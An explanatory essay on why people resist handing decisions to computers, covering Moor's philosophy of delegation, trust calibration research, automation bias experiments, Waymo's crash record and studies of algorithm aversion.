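# Handing Decisions to a Computer: Why People Resist and Whether the Reluctance Is Rational

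## What it means to hand a decision to a computer

Handing a decision to a computer, also called delegation, means letting a machine choose and carry out an action that a person would otherwise have chosen. Banks do it with loan applications, and the owner of a self-driving car does it at every junction. Psychologists study how people respond to such machines, and philosophers ask which decisions people may properly give up. Both try to make sense of people who see good evidence that a machine decides better than they do and still want to decide themselves. Their refusal looks like a mistake, since it seems to lead to more errors and bring no benefit. It may also be sensible, if they doubt the evidence or care about something besides the number of errors.

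### Advice, override and full handover

Suppose a driver is waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic. The car has sensors and a computer that estimates whether the next gap is long enough, and over many thousands of recorded turns, the computer has misjudged gaps less often than drivers have.

The driver can use this computer in several ways. It can give advice by showing "go" or "wait" on a dashboard light, and the driver then turns or stays put. The driver can also hand over the turn but keep an override, the power to cancel or change the machine's decision. The car then turns by itself, but the driver can stop it by braking. Or the driver can hand over the turn without an override, in a car that has no pedals or ignores them during the turn.

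One way to tell these arrangements apart is to ask what happens if the driver does nothing. If the computer only gives advice, the car doesn't turn. If the computer decides, the car turns, and the driver can stop it only if there is an override. Some systems are harder to classify. A National Academies text on unmanned vehicles describes "management by consent", in which the system makes a decision and asks the operator to approve it. This is formally a kind of advice, because nothing happens until the operator agrees. But an operator who approves every proposal with a tap has given up much more control than the name suggests.

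People can be reluctant to take any of these steps. A driver can welcome the dashboard light but refuse to get into the car without pedals, without being inconsistent.

### Whether a computer decides at all

A sceptic might object that the car's computer only calculates and doesn't really make decisions. The philosopher James Moor (1979) addressed this objection in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* by distinguishing two senses of making a decision. In the narrow sense, it is just arriving at a course of action, as when someone picks a card during a card trick. In the broad sense, it also includes finding the possible actions, evaluating them, and selecting one because of that evaluation. The sceptic accepts that computers make decisions in the narrow sense, which a coin toss also satisfies, but denies that they do in the broad sense.

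Moor's counterexample was a checkers program by the computer scientist Arthur Samuel. No known algorithm guaranteed a win or a draw, and exploring every path through the game would have involved perhaps 10^40 choices of moves, so the program had to evaluate positions. It looked a few moves ahead and scored each resulting board with a polynomial whose terms represented configurations of pieces and squares. Over many games, some against itself, it adjusted the weights on these terms and tried new terms. It began as a poor player and eventually beat a champion. Moor considered this a model case of deciding in the broad sense. He did not think it mattered that the program evaluated positions by arithmetic, since a human player could use the same polynomial, only more slowly.

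He also did not think that deciding has to be conscious. Drivers in heavy traffic make many complex decisions while thinking about something else, often without noticing them.

Another objection is that the people who use a computer are the ones who really decide. Moor replied that this confuses the power to decide with the ability to decide. Power comes from being in the right position and having the authority. Many people may be able to make a United States president's decisions, but only one person at a time has the power to, and the president still decides even though voters conferred that power. In the left-turn example, the computer's ability to judge gaps is the same in all the arrangements above, but the driver varies its power. Moor insisted on the word "decision" because delegating the power to decide means delegating control, and people who think of the machine as a mere calculator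 are likely to underestimate how much control they have handed over.

### Clear and fuzzy standards

Moor thought evidence should settle how well computers decide, one activity at a time. He thought the artificial intelligence researchers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell had gone beyond the evidence in 1958, when they predicted that machines would soon handle the whole range of problems open to the human mind. He thought the same of the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who in 1972 called significant further progress extremely unlikely. The program DENDRAL showed why general verdicts were risky. It matched the best human experts at working out the structure of certain families of molecules, but performed at novice level or worse in most of chemistry. Moor's account of what should count as evidence has aged better than his estimate of what computers could do, which dates from 1979.

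That account rests on a difference between clear and fuzzy standards. Under clear standards, observers can classify every decision, or series of decisions, as correct or incorrect. Moor's example is betting on a horse, which either wins or doesn't. A bettor who routinely picks winners, preferably in varied conditions, has shown competence even if he can't say how he does it. If he keeps losing, his explanations don't make up for it. Justifications matter only when the track record is missing or people have reason to distrust it.

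When standards are fuzzy, at least some decisions are hard to classify as correct or incorrect. Moor's examples are choosing a career and grading student essays. Nobody can count a professor's "correct" grades, so anyone who wants to judge the grading has to look at the reasons behind individual grades. Moor thought computers could pass this kind of test too. MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, applied more than 200 rules to recommend drugs for bacterial infections, and it could explain why it requested a piece of information or how it had reached a conclusion. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found 75% of its recommendations acceptable. Some disagreement was unavoidable, since experts also disagree with one another about the right therapy.

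Most decisions, including the left turn, fall between the extremes. Whether the car collides is as clear as the result of a horse race, but it is less clear whether the car should hold up the traffic behind it to wait for a slightly safer gap. Tech Policy Press' *Should we leave it to AI to make our hard choices* reports that the philosopher Ruth Chang makes a similar distinction between non-normative questions, such as which stock will bring the best return, and normative ones, such as which career is best for a person.

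Later writers have doubted that justifications can serve the purpose Moor gave them. *What machines shouldn't do* (2025) argues that people should never delegate evaluations to machines, because nobody can measure how effective an evaluating machine is, and because present AI cannot supply the considerations that would justify its verdicts. The first reason restates the problem of fuzzy standards without refuting Moor's answer to it. The second would be decisive if it were true, but MYCIN is a limited counterexample, since the rules it cited were the rules it had used. A system that gave persuasive reasons unconnected with its choice would formally meet Moor's test but give its user very little basis for judging that choice.

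Human deciders face the same difficulty. Cox (2026), writing on whether machines should replace judges, argues that human judges don't give the kind of explanation that critics demand of machines. But Cox also argues that uncertainty about the right legal or moral standard weakens the claim that machines decide better. No one can show that a machine gets more rulings right without being able to say which rulings are correct. The puzzle of the reluctant driver therefore arises in its pure form only where standards are fairly clear.

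### Three maxims that fail

A computer's ability to make a decision well doesn't settle whether it should be allowed to make it. Moor considered three maxims that would limit computers however well they decided, and found each one plausible but false as a general rule.

One is that computers should never make decisions that humans want to make. This has some merit, because people enjoy making many of their own decisions. Life would be worse if a computer told people which shoe to put on first each morning, even if it did so competently. But if a computer made certain medical decisions so much better than doctors that it saved many lives and prevented much suffering, people's wish to make those decisions themselves would be a weak reason not to use it.

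Another maxim is that computers should never make decisions that humans can make more competently. Moor's counterexamples are dull factory work and prolonged space travel, where it could be morally better to accept somewhat worse decisions from a machine than to put people through years of boredom or danger.

Moor used a hypothetical about driving to challenge the maxim he found most reasonable, that computers should never make decisions that humans cannot override. Suppose that human drivers kill tens of thousands of people in accidents and injure hundreds of thousands, that deaths and injuries fall substantially when computers drive, and that the accident rate soars whenever people override the computer. Moor argued that there would then be a persuasive moral and prudential case for removing the override.

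Suppose the computer would make *m* bad turns in 10,000. A driver with a brake pedal prevents *a* of them but also interrupts some good turns, and *b* of those interruptions end badly, for instance because the car stops halfway across the oncoming lane. The total is then *m − a + b*, so the override helps only if *a* is greater than *b*. If *m* = 5 and the driver prevents four bad turns but spoils ten good ones, the result is eleven bad turns instead of five. The more often the computer decides correctly, the harder the driver's task becomes, because there are fewer errors to catch among almost 10,000 good turns. The calculation treats all bad turns as equally bad, so it can mislead when a rare failure would be catastrophic. Moor's case refutes the maxim as a universal rule, but he only supposed that overrides raise the accident rate, which leaves open how often that is true of real drivers.

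Losing the brake pedal also means giving up less control than it seems, if people can still take the car out of use. Kuflik (1999), in *Computers in control*, argues that people can reasonably defer to a more reliable computer, but not without keeping background oversight. They must be ready to check occasionally that the machine works as they authorized it to, and to revoke its authority if it doesn't. On that basis, a town could allow cars without pedals and ban them after a year with too many crashes.

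### Who sets the goals

Moor concluded from the failed maxims that people should treat computer decision making instrumentally. For each kind of situation, they should find out whether a computer would serve their goals and values better than a human decider. This led him to accept only one prohibition without exceptions, which was that computers should never decide our basic goals and values, or the priorities among them. Examples are human life and happiness, less suffering, and the search for truth. A decision about these can't be checked against further goals, because by definition there are none. Since people want computers to work for human ends, they also have every reason to stop computers from changing those ends. He thought the ban would exclude very little, because people rarely revise their basic goals.

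Intuitively, many people draw the line before basic values are at stake. Conn (2017), in *When Should Machines Make Decisions?*, observes that most people let Google Maps choose the route, and asks whether they are ready to let the car choose the destination. Many would want to choose the destination themselves, even if it is only a restaurant.

The philosopher Deborah Johnson (2025) raises a deeper difficulty in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*. She holds that nobody can keep computers from choosing values, because values are intertwined with the decisions computers make. The left turn supports her view. The car's computer needs some minimum gap before it will go, and a longer gap is safer but makes everyone wait longer, so any minimum involves a trade-off between safety and delay. Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, points out that a bank may tune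 a credit system to keep out risky borrowers even though this turns away some sound ones. Accuracy is then no longer the system's main goal.

Moor could answer that in such cases people set the priority and the computer only applies it. That answer works if an engineer chose the number, but it works less well for a program like Samuel's, which adjusts its own weights, because nobody may have chosen the trade-off. A weaker version of his rule avoids this objection by requiring only that people be able to find out what trade-offs a machine is making and correct the ones they reject.

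### Weizenbaum's objection

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, disagreed with the starting point of Moor's kind of inquiry. In his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he granted that computers could make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgments, and might sometimes get them right. But he argued that they ought not to be given such tasks, because they would always reach their decisions, in words that Moor quotes, "on bases no human being should be willing to accept". Just Tech's short entry on the book, also titled *Computer Power and Human Reason*, describes the underlying distinction between deciding, which is computation that people can program, and choosing, which is the product of judgment and can take in emotions and other things that don't reduce to mathematics.

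In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) wrote that he saw no way to set a limit on the intelligence a computer could attain. But he argued that a computer gets its knowledge of the world through a different history from a human being's, so its intelligence must remain alien to certain human affairs. He was replying to a hostile review by the artificial intelligence researcher John McCarthy, who had read him as claiming that computers are stupid.

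Moor answered that this confuses lack of information with lack of competence. A physician from outside a community may make better medical decisions than anyone in it, and a computer that never has an infection may be very good at treating them. He also found "bases" ambiguous, because it could mean the machine's internal workings or the justifications it could offer. Weizenbaum had not shown that people must always reject either one. He had claimed that a computer could not support its rulings with detailed precedents and a superb theory of justice, but Moor thought one might do so one day, though perhaps none ever will.

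This reply succeeds against the words "always and necessarily", which Weizenbaum did use, but it does not address another of his objections, which is unrelated to competence. In his response to McCarthy, he asked what machine psychotherapy would do to patients. He pointed out that prefrontal lobotomy also "cures" some disorders while harming the patient. He feared that patients treated by a machine would come to see themselves as objects, and excellent justifications from the machine would not prevent that.

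Susienka applies this line of thought to AI. She argues that when a judge sentences someone to life in prison, or an insurer refuses to cover a life-saving treatment, the person affected is owed a human being who appreciates what is at stake for them and takes on the decision. An AI's decision would fail them in this respect even if human experts agreed that it was correct. Her argument concerns judges, doctors and citizens, who have duties to particular people, and she treats self-driving cars as a different kind of case, so it lends little support to the driver at the junction. Kuflik's examples of things people should do for themselves, choosing a friend's gift and solving the daily crossword, don't support that driver either, unless the driver values driving for its own sake.

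Moor and Weizenbaum disagree less here than their tone suggests. Moor's instrumental view requires people to consider consequences, and damage to a patient's self-image is one. Weizenbaum presented his fear as a belief about what machine therapy would do to human culture, which evidence could support or undermine. They still disagree about whether a large enough gain in cures could ever outweigh such a loss.

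### What would make reluctance rational

Here, reluctance to hand over a decision is rational if it serves the person's own aims and moral views, given the evidence they have. Accuracy needn't be the only aim. A driver who enjoys driving, and who knows and accepts that a crash is slightly more likely than if the computer drove, is not misjudging the computer. Moral views matter because other people on the road bear part of the risk. A driver who thinks it wrong to endanger them for pleasure has a reason to let the computer drive, however much they enjoy driving.

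The clause about evidence means that whether a refusal is rational depends on what the driver had reason to believe at the time. A driver who has only the manufacturer's word for the car's record may reasonably refuse to hand over control, even if the car is in fact excellent. Someone who refuses on a whim, and later learns that the car had a dangerous fault, was lucky rather than rational. The most common irrational refusal would come from someone who wants above all to arrive safely and accepts that the computer is safer, but defeats that aim by driving anyway because being at the wheel feels safer.

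Why people are reluctant to hand a decision to a computer is a separate question from whether they should be. Experiments can investigate what causes the reluctance, but judging whether it is justified takes argument about aims and evidence as well as data. A person may have a good reason to refuse but refuse because of something else. For example, a driver may distrust a self-driving car because of a film about runaway robots, while it is snowing and the car's whole record comes from dry roads. The snow would justify refusing to let the car drive, even though the driver never considered it.

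## How people come to trust a machine too much or too little

A driver may distrust self-driving cars because of a film, without ever having used one. Whether they correct that opinion depends partly on whether they use one. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 paper by the engineers Lee and See, reviews the research on how people form and revise such opinions. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent, whether a person or a machine, will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could lose something.

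Trust here means an attitude toward a machine, whereas relying on the machine is an action. A driver may trust the car's computer but steer by hand because there is no time to switch it on. Another may doubt the computer but use it anyway because they are busy with something else. Trust makes people more likely to rely on a machine, but workload, time pressure and confidence in their own skill also affect whether they do.

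### The loop and where it breaks

Lee and See describe trust and reliance as a loop. People's beliefs about a machine shape their trust in it, and that trust affects whether they rely on it. When they do rely on it, they see how it behaves and revise their beliefs. If the machine is better than they expected, relying on it should correct their low expectations.

The loop breaks if a person never relies on the machine, because they then see nothing that could change their mind. This is a bigger problem with machines that act than with machines that advise. If a dashboard light signals when to turn, a driver can ignore it and still notice how often it was right, but a driver who turns a self-driving car by hand never finds out how the car would have turned. Lee and See make the same point about automatic pump controllers, which operators can observe only while relying on them. They suggest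 this may be one reason trust doesn't fully recover when a machine becomes more reliable.

A simple model shows how much initial trust can matter. Let *T* be a driver's trust in the car and *C* the driver's confidence in their own driving, both on a scale from 0 to 1, and suppose the driver uses the car's computer only when *T* is greater than *C*. After each trip with the computer, trust moves a tenth of the way towards the computer's performance, *R*, so the new trust is *T* + 0.1(*R* − *T*). After a trip by hand, trust stays the same. If *C* is 0.80 and *R* is 0.95, a driver who starts with trust of 0.82 will have 0.833 after one trip and will gradually approach 0.95. A driver who starts at 0.78 will never use the computer, so their trust will stay at 0.78. If the first driver's first trip goes badly, with *R* at 0.5, their trust drops to 0.788 and they stop using the computer too.

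The model simplifies real trust, but it has some support. Lee and See report that a similar equation, in which a fault reduces trust most at first and less as time passes, accounted for 60% to 86% of the variation in how operators relied on an automatic controller. They also argue that small differences in initial trust can lead one operator to use the machine all the time and another to avoid it.

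People can also misjudge their own ability. In one experiment that Lee and See cite, participants were more confident in themselves than in an automated system that was modelled on their own behaviour and performed exactly as well as they did. In another, a navigation aid's errors reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a city they knew well, where they were more confident in their own route-finding.

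People check a machine less often once they trust it, so they may miss its occasional faults and come to trust it even more.

Evidence from other people can help with both problems, but relying on it is risky. Lee and See describe research in which people responded more slowly to warnings after false alarms. A rumour that false alarms were rarer than they were counteracted this effect. Hearsay can therefore restore trust in a machine even when its performance doesn't justify it. A published record of the machine's performance is a better guide, provided people can check how the publisher compiled it.

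### Performance, process and purpose

Lee and See distinguish three kinds of information that people base their trust on. Performance is what the machine does, such as how many left turns a car has completed without a collision. Process is how it works, such as whether it can measure the speed of an oncoming motorcycle in the dark. Purpose is why its designers built it. A car designed to drive itself deserves a different kind of trust from one designed to keep its lane on a motorway.

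Machines don't have motives as people do, so trusting a machine's purpose means trusting what its designers intended. People can have this trust before they have any experience with the machine. When experimenters gave operators a written description of what an automatic system was for, the operators started out with a high level of this trust.

People also draw inferences from one kind of information to another. Someone who knows how the car detects motorcycles can guess how it will behave in the dark without having seen it there. Trust that rests on only one kind of information tends to be fragile, because a single surprise can destroy it. This may explain why predictability matters so much. Lee and See report that a small fault with unpredictable results reduced trust more than a large but constant one, and that people continue to rely on a faulty machine if they know about the fault in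 advance. A driver who knows that the car always stops too far from the kerb can allow for it. A driver whose car sometimes brakes for no visible reason has no idea what else it might do. (How people react to seeing an algorithm make a mistake is the subject of the next section.)

### What calibrated trust requires

Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with the machine's reliability. Lee and See call trust that exceeds a machine's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. They add two requirements, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how much trust changes with capability, so it is poor if a person trusts a very good machine and a mediocre one almost equally. Specificity is how much trust depends on the function the machine is carrying out and the conditions at the time.

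Suppose a car misjudges one left turn in 10,000 on dry roads and one in 100 in snow, and a tenth of its left turns are in snow. Overall, it misjudges about one left turn in 900. A driver whose trust matches this average looks well calibrated, but overestimates the risk on dry roads about elevenfold and underestimates it in snow about ninefold. To avoid both errors, the driver needs separate error rates for each condition, which few manufacturers' headline figures would provide.

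A driver can trust a car exactly as much as its reliability warrants and still not know whether to let it make a turn. If the driver misjudges one turn in 50 in snow, the car is the better choice there despite its poor record. The driver has to know their own reliability as well as the car's, and research on self-confidence gives little reason to think that people do.

### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

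In 1997 the human factors researchers Parasuraman and Riley introduced terms for how people use and misuse automation. Use is voluntarily switching automation on or off. Misuse is relying on it too much, which can lead people to monitor it badly or make biased decisions. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*. Its automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground.

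Disuse is the opposite failure, in which people reject automation that would have helped them. Some paper mill operators, for example, refused to use automated controllers. As with the reluctant driver, though, whether such a refusal is a mistake depends on the person's own aims.

The fourth term, abuse, applies to designers and managers rather than users. It means automating functions without proper regard for the effect on human performance, which leaves the operator with whatever tasks remain. Parasuraman and Riley point out that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse. An accident investigator who finds that the operator wasn't paying attention should therefore also ask whether anyone could have paid attention in that job.

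### Automation bias in a simulated cockpit

Automation bias means following a machine's output, or its lack of a warning, against other available evidence. The standard experiment is in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999). Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, gives a fuller account of what appears to be the same experiment.

Eighty students took part in a simplified flight simulation. They used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. Each session had 100 events that required pressing a button, such as when a gauge entered its red zone. Half the students also had a computer that announced events and told them what to do. The experimenters told these students that the computer could make mistakes but that the gauges and the map were always accurate. The computer failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction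 six other times.

Students with the computer missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six (3%). Students with the computer also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%), even though the correct information was on the screen. All but one of these students followed at least one wrong instruction.

These students underestimated the computer. It correctly announced 94% of events, but their average estimate was 81%. Students who agreed that the computer let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds. This suggests that people can rely too heavily on a machine without overestimating it, because they leave the checking to it.

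In the 1999 paper, students with the computer responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events on average, and students without it to 83.68. According to the abstract, participants without the computer outperformed those with it, but this is true only of the events on which the computer failed. Students with the computer gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events where it was right, and about 6 fewer on the 12 where it was wrong. If students behaved the same way whatever its failure rate, the computer would do more good than harm until it failed on about one event in five. This calculation, like the earlier one about the override, treats all errors as equally bad.

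Students who take part for course credit have little reason to be careful, so pilots are a better test. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the cockpit's alert system falsely reported an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots beforehand that they had five other indicators of a fire. Nearly all of them shut down the engine, although they later said in a questionnaire that the message alone wasn't enough to diagnose a fire.

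In a second experiment with 144 students, Skitka found that adding a second crew member didn't reduce either kind of error. Neither did telling students that they must verify the computer's instructions, or displaying the word "Verify" beside each one. Students who were taught about automation bias followed fewer wrong instructions, an average of 2.59 out of six compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but the teaching made no difference to how many events they missed.

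Inattention can be reasonable, because checking takes time and effort. Lee and See mention the view that operators may be weighing that effort against the probability of a failure. Suppose checking an instruction takes effort *c*, the machine is wrong with probability *p*, and an undetected error does harm *L*, measured in the same units as *c*. Checking is then worthwhile only if *pL* is greater than *c*. As the machine improves, *p* falls, and it makes sense to check less often. This doesn't excuse the pilots, who by their own account should have looked at the other indicators before shutting down an engine.

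### The ironies of automation

The psychologist Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that the problem is often the supervisor's job itself. She was writing mainly about industrial plants, where designers automated normal operation and left people to deal with emergencies. Designers who consider operators unreliable try to remove them, but still rely on them for the tasks nobody knows how to automate.

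People lose skills they don't practise. An experienced operator can move a plant smoothly to a new level of output with a few adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and then overcorrects. Bainbridge warned that an experienced operator who has only watched a machine for a long time may become inexperienced again. When that operator has to take over, something has probably gone wrong with the plant, so the task requires more skill than usual.

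A supervisor also lacks an up-to-date grasp of what is going on. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for how the plant was running. Someone who suddenly takes over from a machine has to act without that preparation.

People also miss more of a machine's failures when other tasks compete for their attention. Bainbridge went too far in concluding that monitoring for rare faults is humanly impossible. She cited experiments in which, after about half an hour, even highly motivated people couldn't effectively watch a display on which very little happened. But Lee and See cite a study in which people whose only task was to monitor an automated system noticed almost all of its failures. People who had other tasks as well did much worse, and later studies with experienced pilots and rare faults gave the same result.

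Designers install a computer because it decides better or faster than the operator, and then ask the operator to check its decisions. If the computer weighs more factors than a person can follow, the operator can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable. Unsurprisingly, some operators therefore prefer to take back control. Bainbridge knew of a plant where operators switched to manual operation at night unless managers were present. This may be disuse by Parasuraman and Riley's definitions, but Bainbridge pointed out that operators who keep up their skill know they can take over if they have to.

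These arguments apply to the override from the previous section, where a driver with a brake pedal prevents *a* bad turns and causes *b* others. Loss of practice and attention reduces *a*, and taking over in a hurry with little information increases *b*. Bainbridge's paper doesn't measure either effect, and it isn't about cars, but drivers have much less time to take over than operators in most plants. If a driver travelling at 100 kilometres an hour needed five seconds to look up, understand the situation and regain control, the car would cover almost 140 metres in the meantime. Bainbridge thought that failures that develop within seconds required a reliable automatic response, and that engineers shouldn't build the system if they couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable.

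Other remedies are possible when failures develop more slowly. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift. Lee and See report an experiment in which ten minutes of manual control substantially improved people's detection of later failures. Practice doesn't remove the basic conflict, because a more reliable machine still gives its supervisor less experience. Bainbridge therefore thought that the most successful systems might need the most spending on training. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* finds that, three decades later, technology is faster and more reliable but the ironies she described remain.

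### The safety record of driverless cars

Driverless taxis avoid the problem of the inattentive supervisor because nobody sits at the wheel. They also come closer than most machines to the case where reluctance is puzzling, because people can compare their record with that of human drivers. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has the largest record. Its *Safety Impact* covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026 and gives the following rates of crashes per million miles, regardless of fault.

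| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

The last row rests on very few crashes. Waymo estimates that its cars had 55 fewer such crashes than human drivers would have had, which implies about 3 instead of 58. If the human figure is exact, the 95% confidence interval for the true reduction runs from about 85% to 99%. Fatal crashes are rarer still. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives the American rate as roughly 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles, so human drivers would have had only three or four over Waymo's whole distance.

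Waymo compiles these figures about its own product, which is a reason for caution. The best peer-reviewed evidence also comes from Waymo, which lists *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, among its own research. The study covers 56.7 million miles up to January 2025 and compares Waymo's cars with human drivers in the same places, on the same types of road and in the same types of vehicle. It found that Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury-causing crashes with other vehicles at intersections (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). None of the 11 types of crash was significantly more common with Waymo.

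Outsiders can recount the crashes from reports that federal regulators require and publish. The mileage is harder to check because it comes from Waymo, but the company would have had to overstate it more than fivefold to hide an injury rate as high as that of human drivers.

Waymo also raises the recorded human crash rate, because drivers fail to report about 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, instead of 82%.

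Insurance claims provide evidence that doesn't depend on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles, carried out by the insurer Swiss Re in collaboration with Waymo. Property damage claims were 88% lower than for human drivers in general, and injury claims were 92% lower. Compared with human drivers in the newest cars, which have better safety equipment, they were 86% and 90% lower, so Waymo's advantage probably doesn't come mainly from comparing new cars with old ones.

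Another way to avoid relying on a company's mileage is to look only at which kinds of crash occur. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does this for all driverless operators that report to the regulator, and its results point the same way as those of Kusano and colleagues. But this breakdown doesn't measure how often the cars crash. The paper also mentions a less favourable earlier comparison, which found automated cars less likely than human drivers to have accidents in most matched situations, but 5.25 times as likely at dawn or dusk and about twice as likely when turning. The turning result is hard to reconcile with Waymo's figures for intersections, unless the studies differ in which cars and crashes they included. It still gives a driver who worries about left turns a reason to look beyond the overall average.

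### Whose driving, and on which roads

Waymo's record justifies a good deal of trust in its taxis on the city streets where they have driven. It is much weaker evidence of how they would perform in other conditions, because none of those cities gets much snow and the human crash rates used for comparison exclude freeways.

The human rates also include people who drive drunk, tired or distracted. Waymo acknowledges that it can't give a separate rate for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody knows how many miles they drive. Careful drivers may therefore object that the comparison doesn't apply to them, but they would have to be more than five times as safe as the average driver in the same places to match Waymo's rate of injury crashes. A few drivers may be that safe, but a few years without a crash isn't enough evidence that someone is one of them.

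A passenger's own experience is an equally weak guide to how safe the car is. Someone who rides 5,000 miles a year would be in a car involved in an injury crash about once in 300 years at Waymo's rate, and about once in 53 years at the human rate. Their chance of getting through a year without such a crash is 99.7% at Waymo's rate and 98.1% at the human rate. The passenger can therefore learn almost nothing about which rate applies from a year of uneventful rides, although those rides will probably make them feel much safer.

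The trust loop is seriously limited because experience corrects mistaken beliefs only about things that happen often, such as jerky braking or missed exits. It can't correct beliefs about rare crashes, because nearly everyone will have the same experience whether a driverless car is safer than a human driver or several times more dangerous. A ride may get rid of a fear that came from a film, but only the pooled crash record can make the resulting trust reasonable. Someone who has never been in a driverless car can also have calibrated trust in it if they understand that record.

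### When the driver still has to supervise

Driver-assistance systems steer and brake but need the driver to watch the road and take over when necessary. With these systems, the same weakness of personal experience encourages overtrust. Suppose a system makes a dangerous mistake once every 5,000 miles on average, and each mistake would injure someone if the driver didn't step in. Someone who drives 1,000 miles a month would have about a 55% chance of seeing no such mistake in the first three months, and the system would then seem flawless. Without a driver to step in, it would cause injury crashes at more than 50 times the rate of the human drivers in Waymo's comparison.

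A driver in this position is much like Skitka's students, who had a computer that was usually right and other things to do. Knowing that the system is imperfect may not be enough to keep the driver's eyes on the road. If a manufacturer designs a system that gives the driver nothing to do for hours and then requires an instant response, the resulting crashes may be due more to abuse, in Parasuraman and Riley's sense, than to the driver's carelessness.

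Raw crash counts can't show how common this kind of overtrust is. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* notes that Tesla accounts for most of the reported crashes involving driver assistance, but that this reflects the size of its fleet and doesn't necessarily mean a higher risk per mile. Waymo's record can't show how safe driver assistance is either, because Waymo's taxis drive themselves, while driver assistance relies on a person watching the road. Drivers who look away from the road because driverless taxis are safe are judging one system by another's record, and so are people who refuse a driverless taxi because a driver-assistance system crashed.

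## Why people reject an algorithm that outperforms them

Psychologists were comparing human judgement with mechanical rules long before people could ride in driverless cars. In their research, an algorithm is any fixed procedure that turns information into a forecast, such as a formula that predicts a student's grades from test scores. Algorithm aversion means preferring a human judge to an algorithm that performs as well or better. How much this preference harms people depends on how often algorithms do better, and by how much.

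### Formulas against experts

The psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of making forecasts in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. In clinical prediction, an expert studies the information about a case and forms an overall judgement. In statistical prediction, a formula combines the information. Meehl reviewed 20 studies on subjects such as academic performance and parole violations, and the formulas made better forecasts than the experts, as Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) recount in *Algorithm Aversion*. The experts whose forecasts were worse did not readily believe this result.

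The formulas don't have to be sophisticated. Statisticians usually choose the weights that best fit past cases. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) presents evidence that even "improper" models, which use other weights, beat clinical intuition at predicting a numerical outcome from numerical information. These include models that give every factor the same weight.

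*The surprising power of simple predictions* (Harford, 2026) gives the example of a rule that predicts whether a couple is happy by checking whether they have sex more often than they argue. In one set of data, the rule correctly classified all 12 unhappy couples and 28 of the 30 happy ones, or 40 of 42 in total. Calling every couple happy would have been right for only 30. The sample is tiny and no expert competed against the rule, but Harford reports that later small studies reached the same conclusion.

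Such crude rules can beat experts because people are better at gathering information than at combining it. An admissions officer may give essays a lot of weight in the morning and very little in the afternoon, while a formula gives them the same weight every time.

The standard summary of this research is *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), by Grove, Zald and colleagues, a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies) that covers 136 studies of human health and behaviour. Mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average, and substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. Pollock reports in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* that the clinicians were more accurate in no more than 5%, or at most six or seven studies. Neither method had a substantial lead in roughly half of the studies. Someone who prefers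 the expert in those cases gives up little accuracy, although a formula may be cheaper.

An expert can beat a formula by knowing something the formula leaves out. A formula that predicts exam results from past grades doesn't account for the wrist a student broke yesterday. But such knowledge helps experts only if they can tell the details that matter from those that only seem to. Dietvorst and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who knew more about the subject relied less on a decision rule and made worse predictions as a result.

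### Watching an algorithm make mistakes

Dietvorst and colleagues tested whether seeing an algorithm make mistakes turns people against it. They ran five studies with about 2,400 participants. In the first, 361 people played admissions officers for a business school. For each of a series of real past applicants, they read eight facts, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted how the applicant had ranked among their classmates. A statistical model also predicted the rankings from the same facts.

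Some participants first made 15 practice forecasts and saw how accurate their forecasts were. Others saw how accurate the model was, saw both sets of results, or skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would count in a paid round of ten, in which each forecast within five percentiles of the truth earned a dollar. Participants would have earned an average of $1.78 with the model and $1.38 with their own forecasts. The choice applied to the whole round and they couldn't combine the two, so choosing the model was closer to handing over a decision than to taking advice.

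Participants who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it than participants who hadn't. Seeing their own errors didn't make people significantly less likely to choose themselves. The pattern was the same when participants chose between the model and another person's forecasts, and when the task was to rank American states by number of airline passengers, although people's errors on that task were almost twice as large as the model's. Even participants who had seen the model outperform the human chose it less often than those who hadn't seen its results. This difference was statistically significant in three of the four studies that tested it.

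The effect is easy to exaggerate. In the largest study, among participants who expected the model to make more perfect forecasts than they would, 63% chose it if they hadn't seen its results and 55% did if they had. So more than a third of those who hadn't seen the model make any mistakes rejected it, even though they considered it better.

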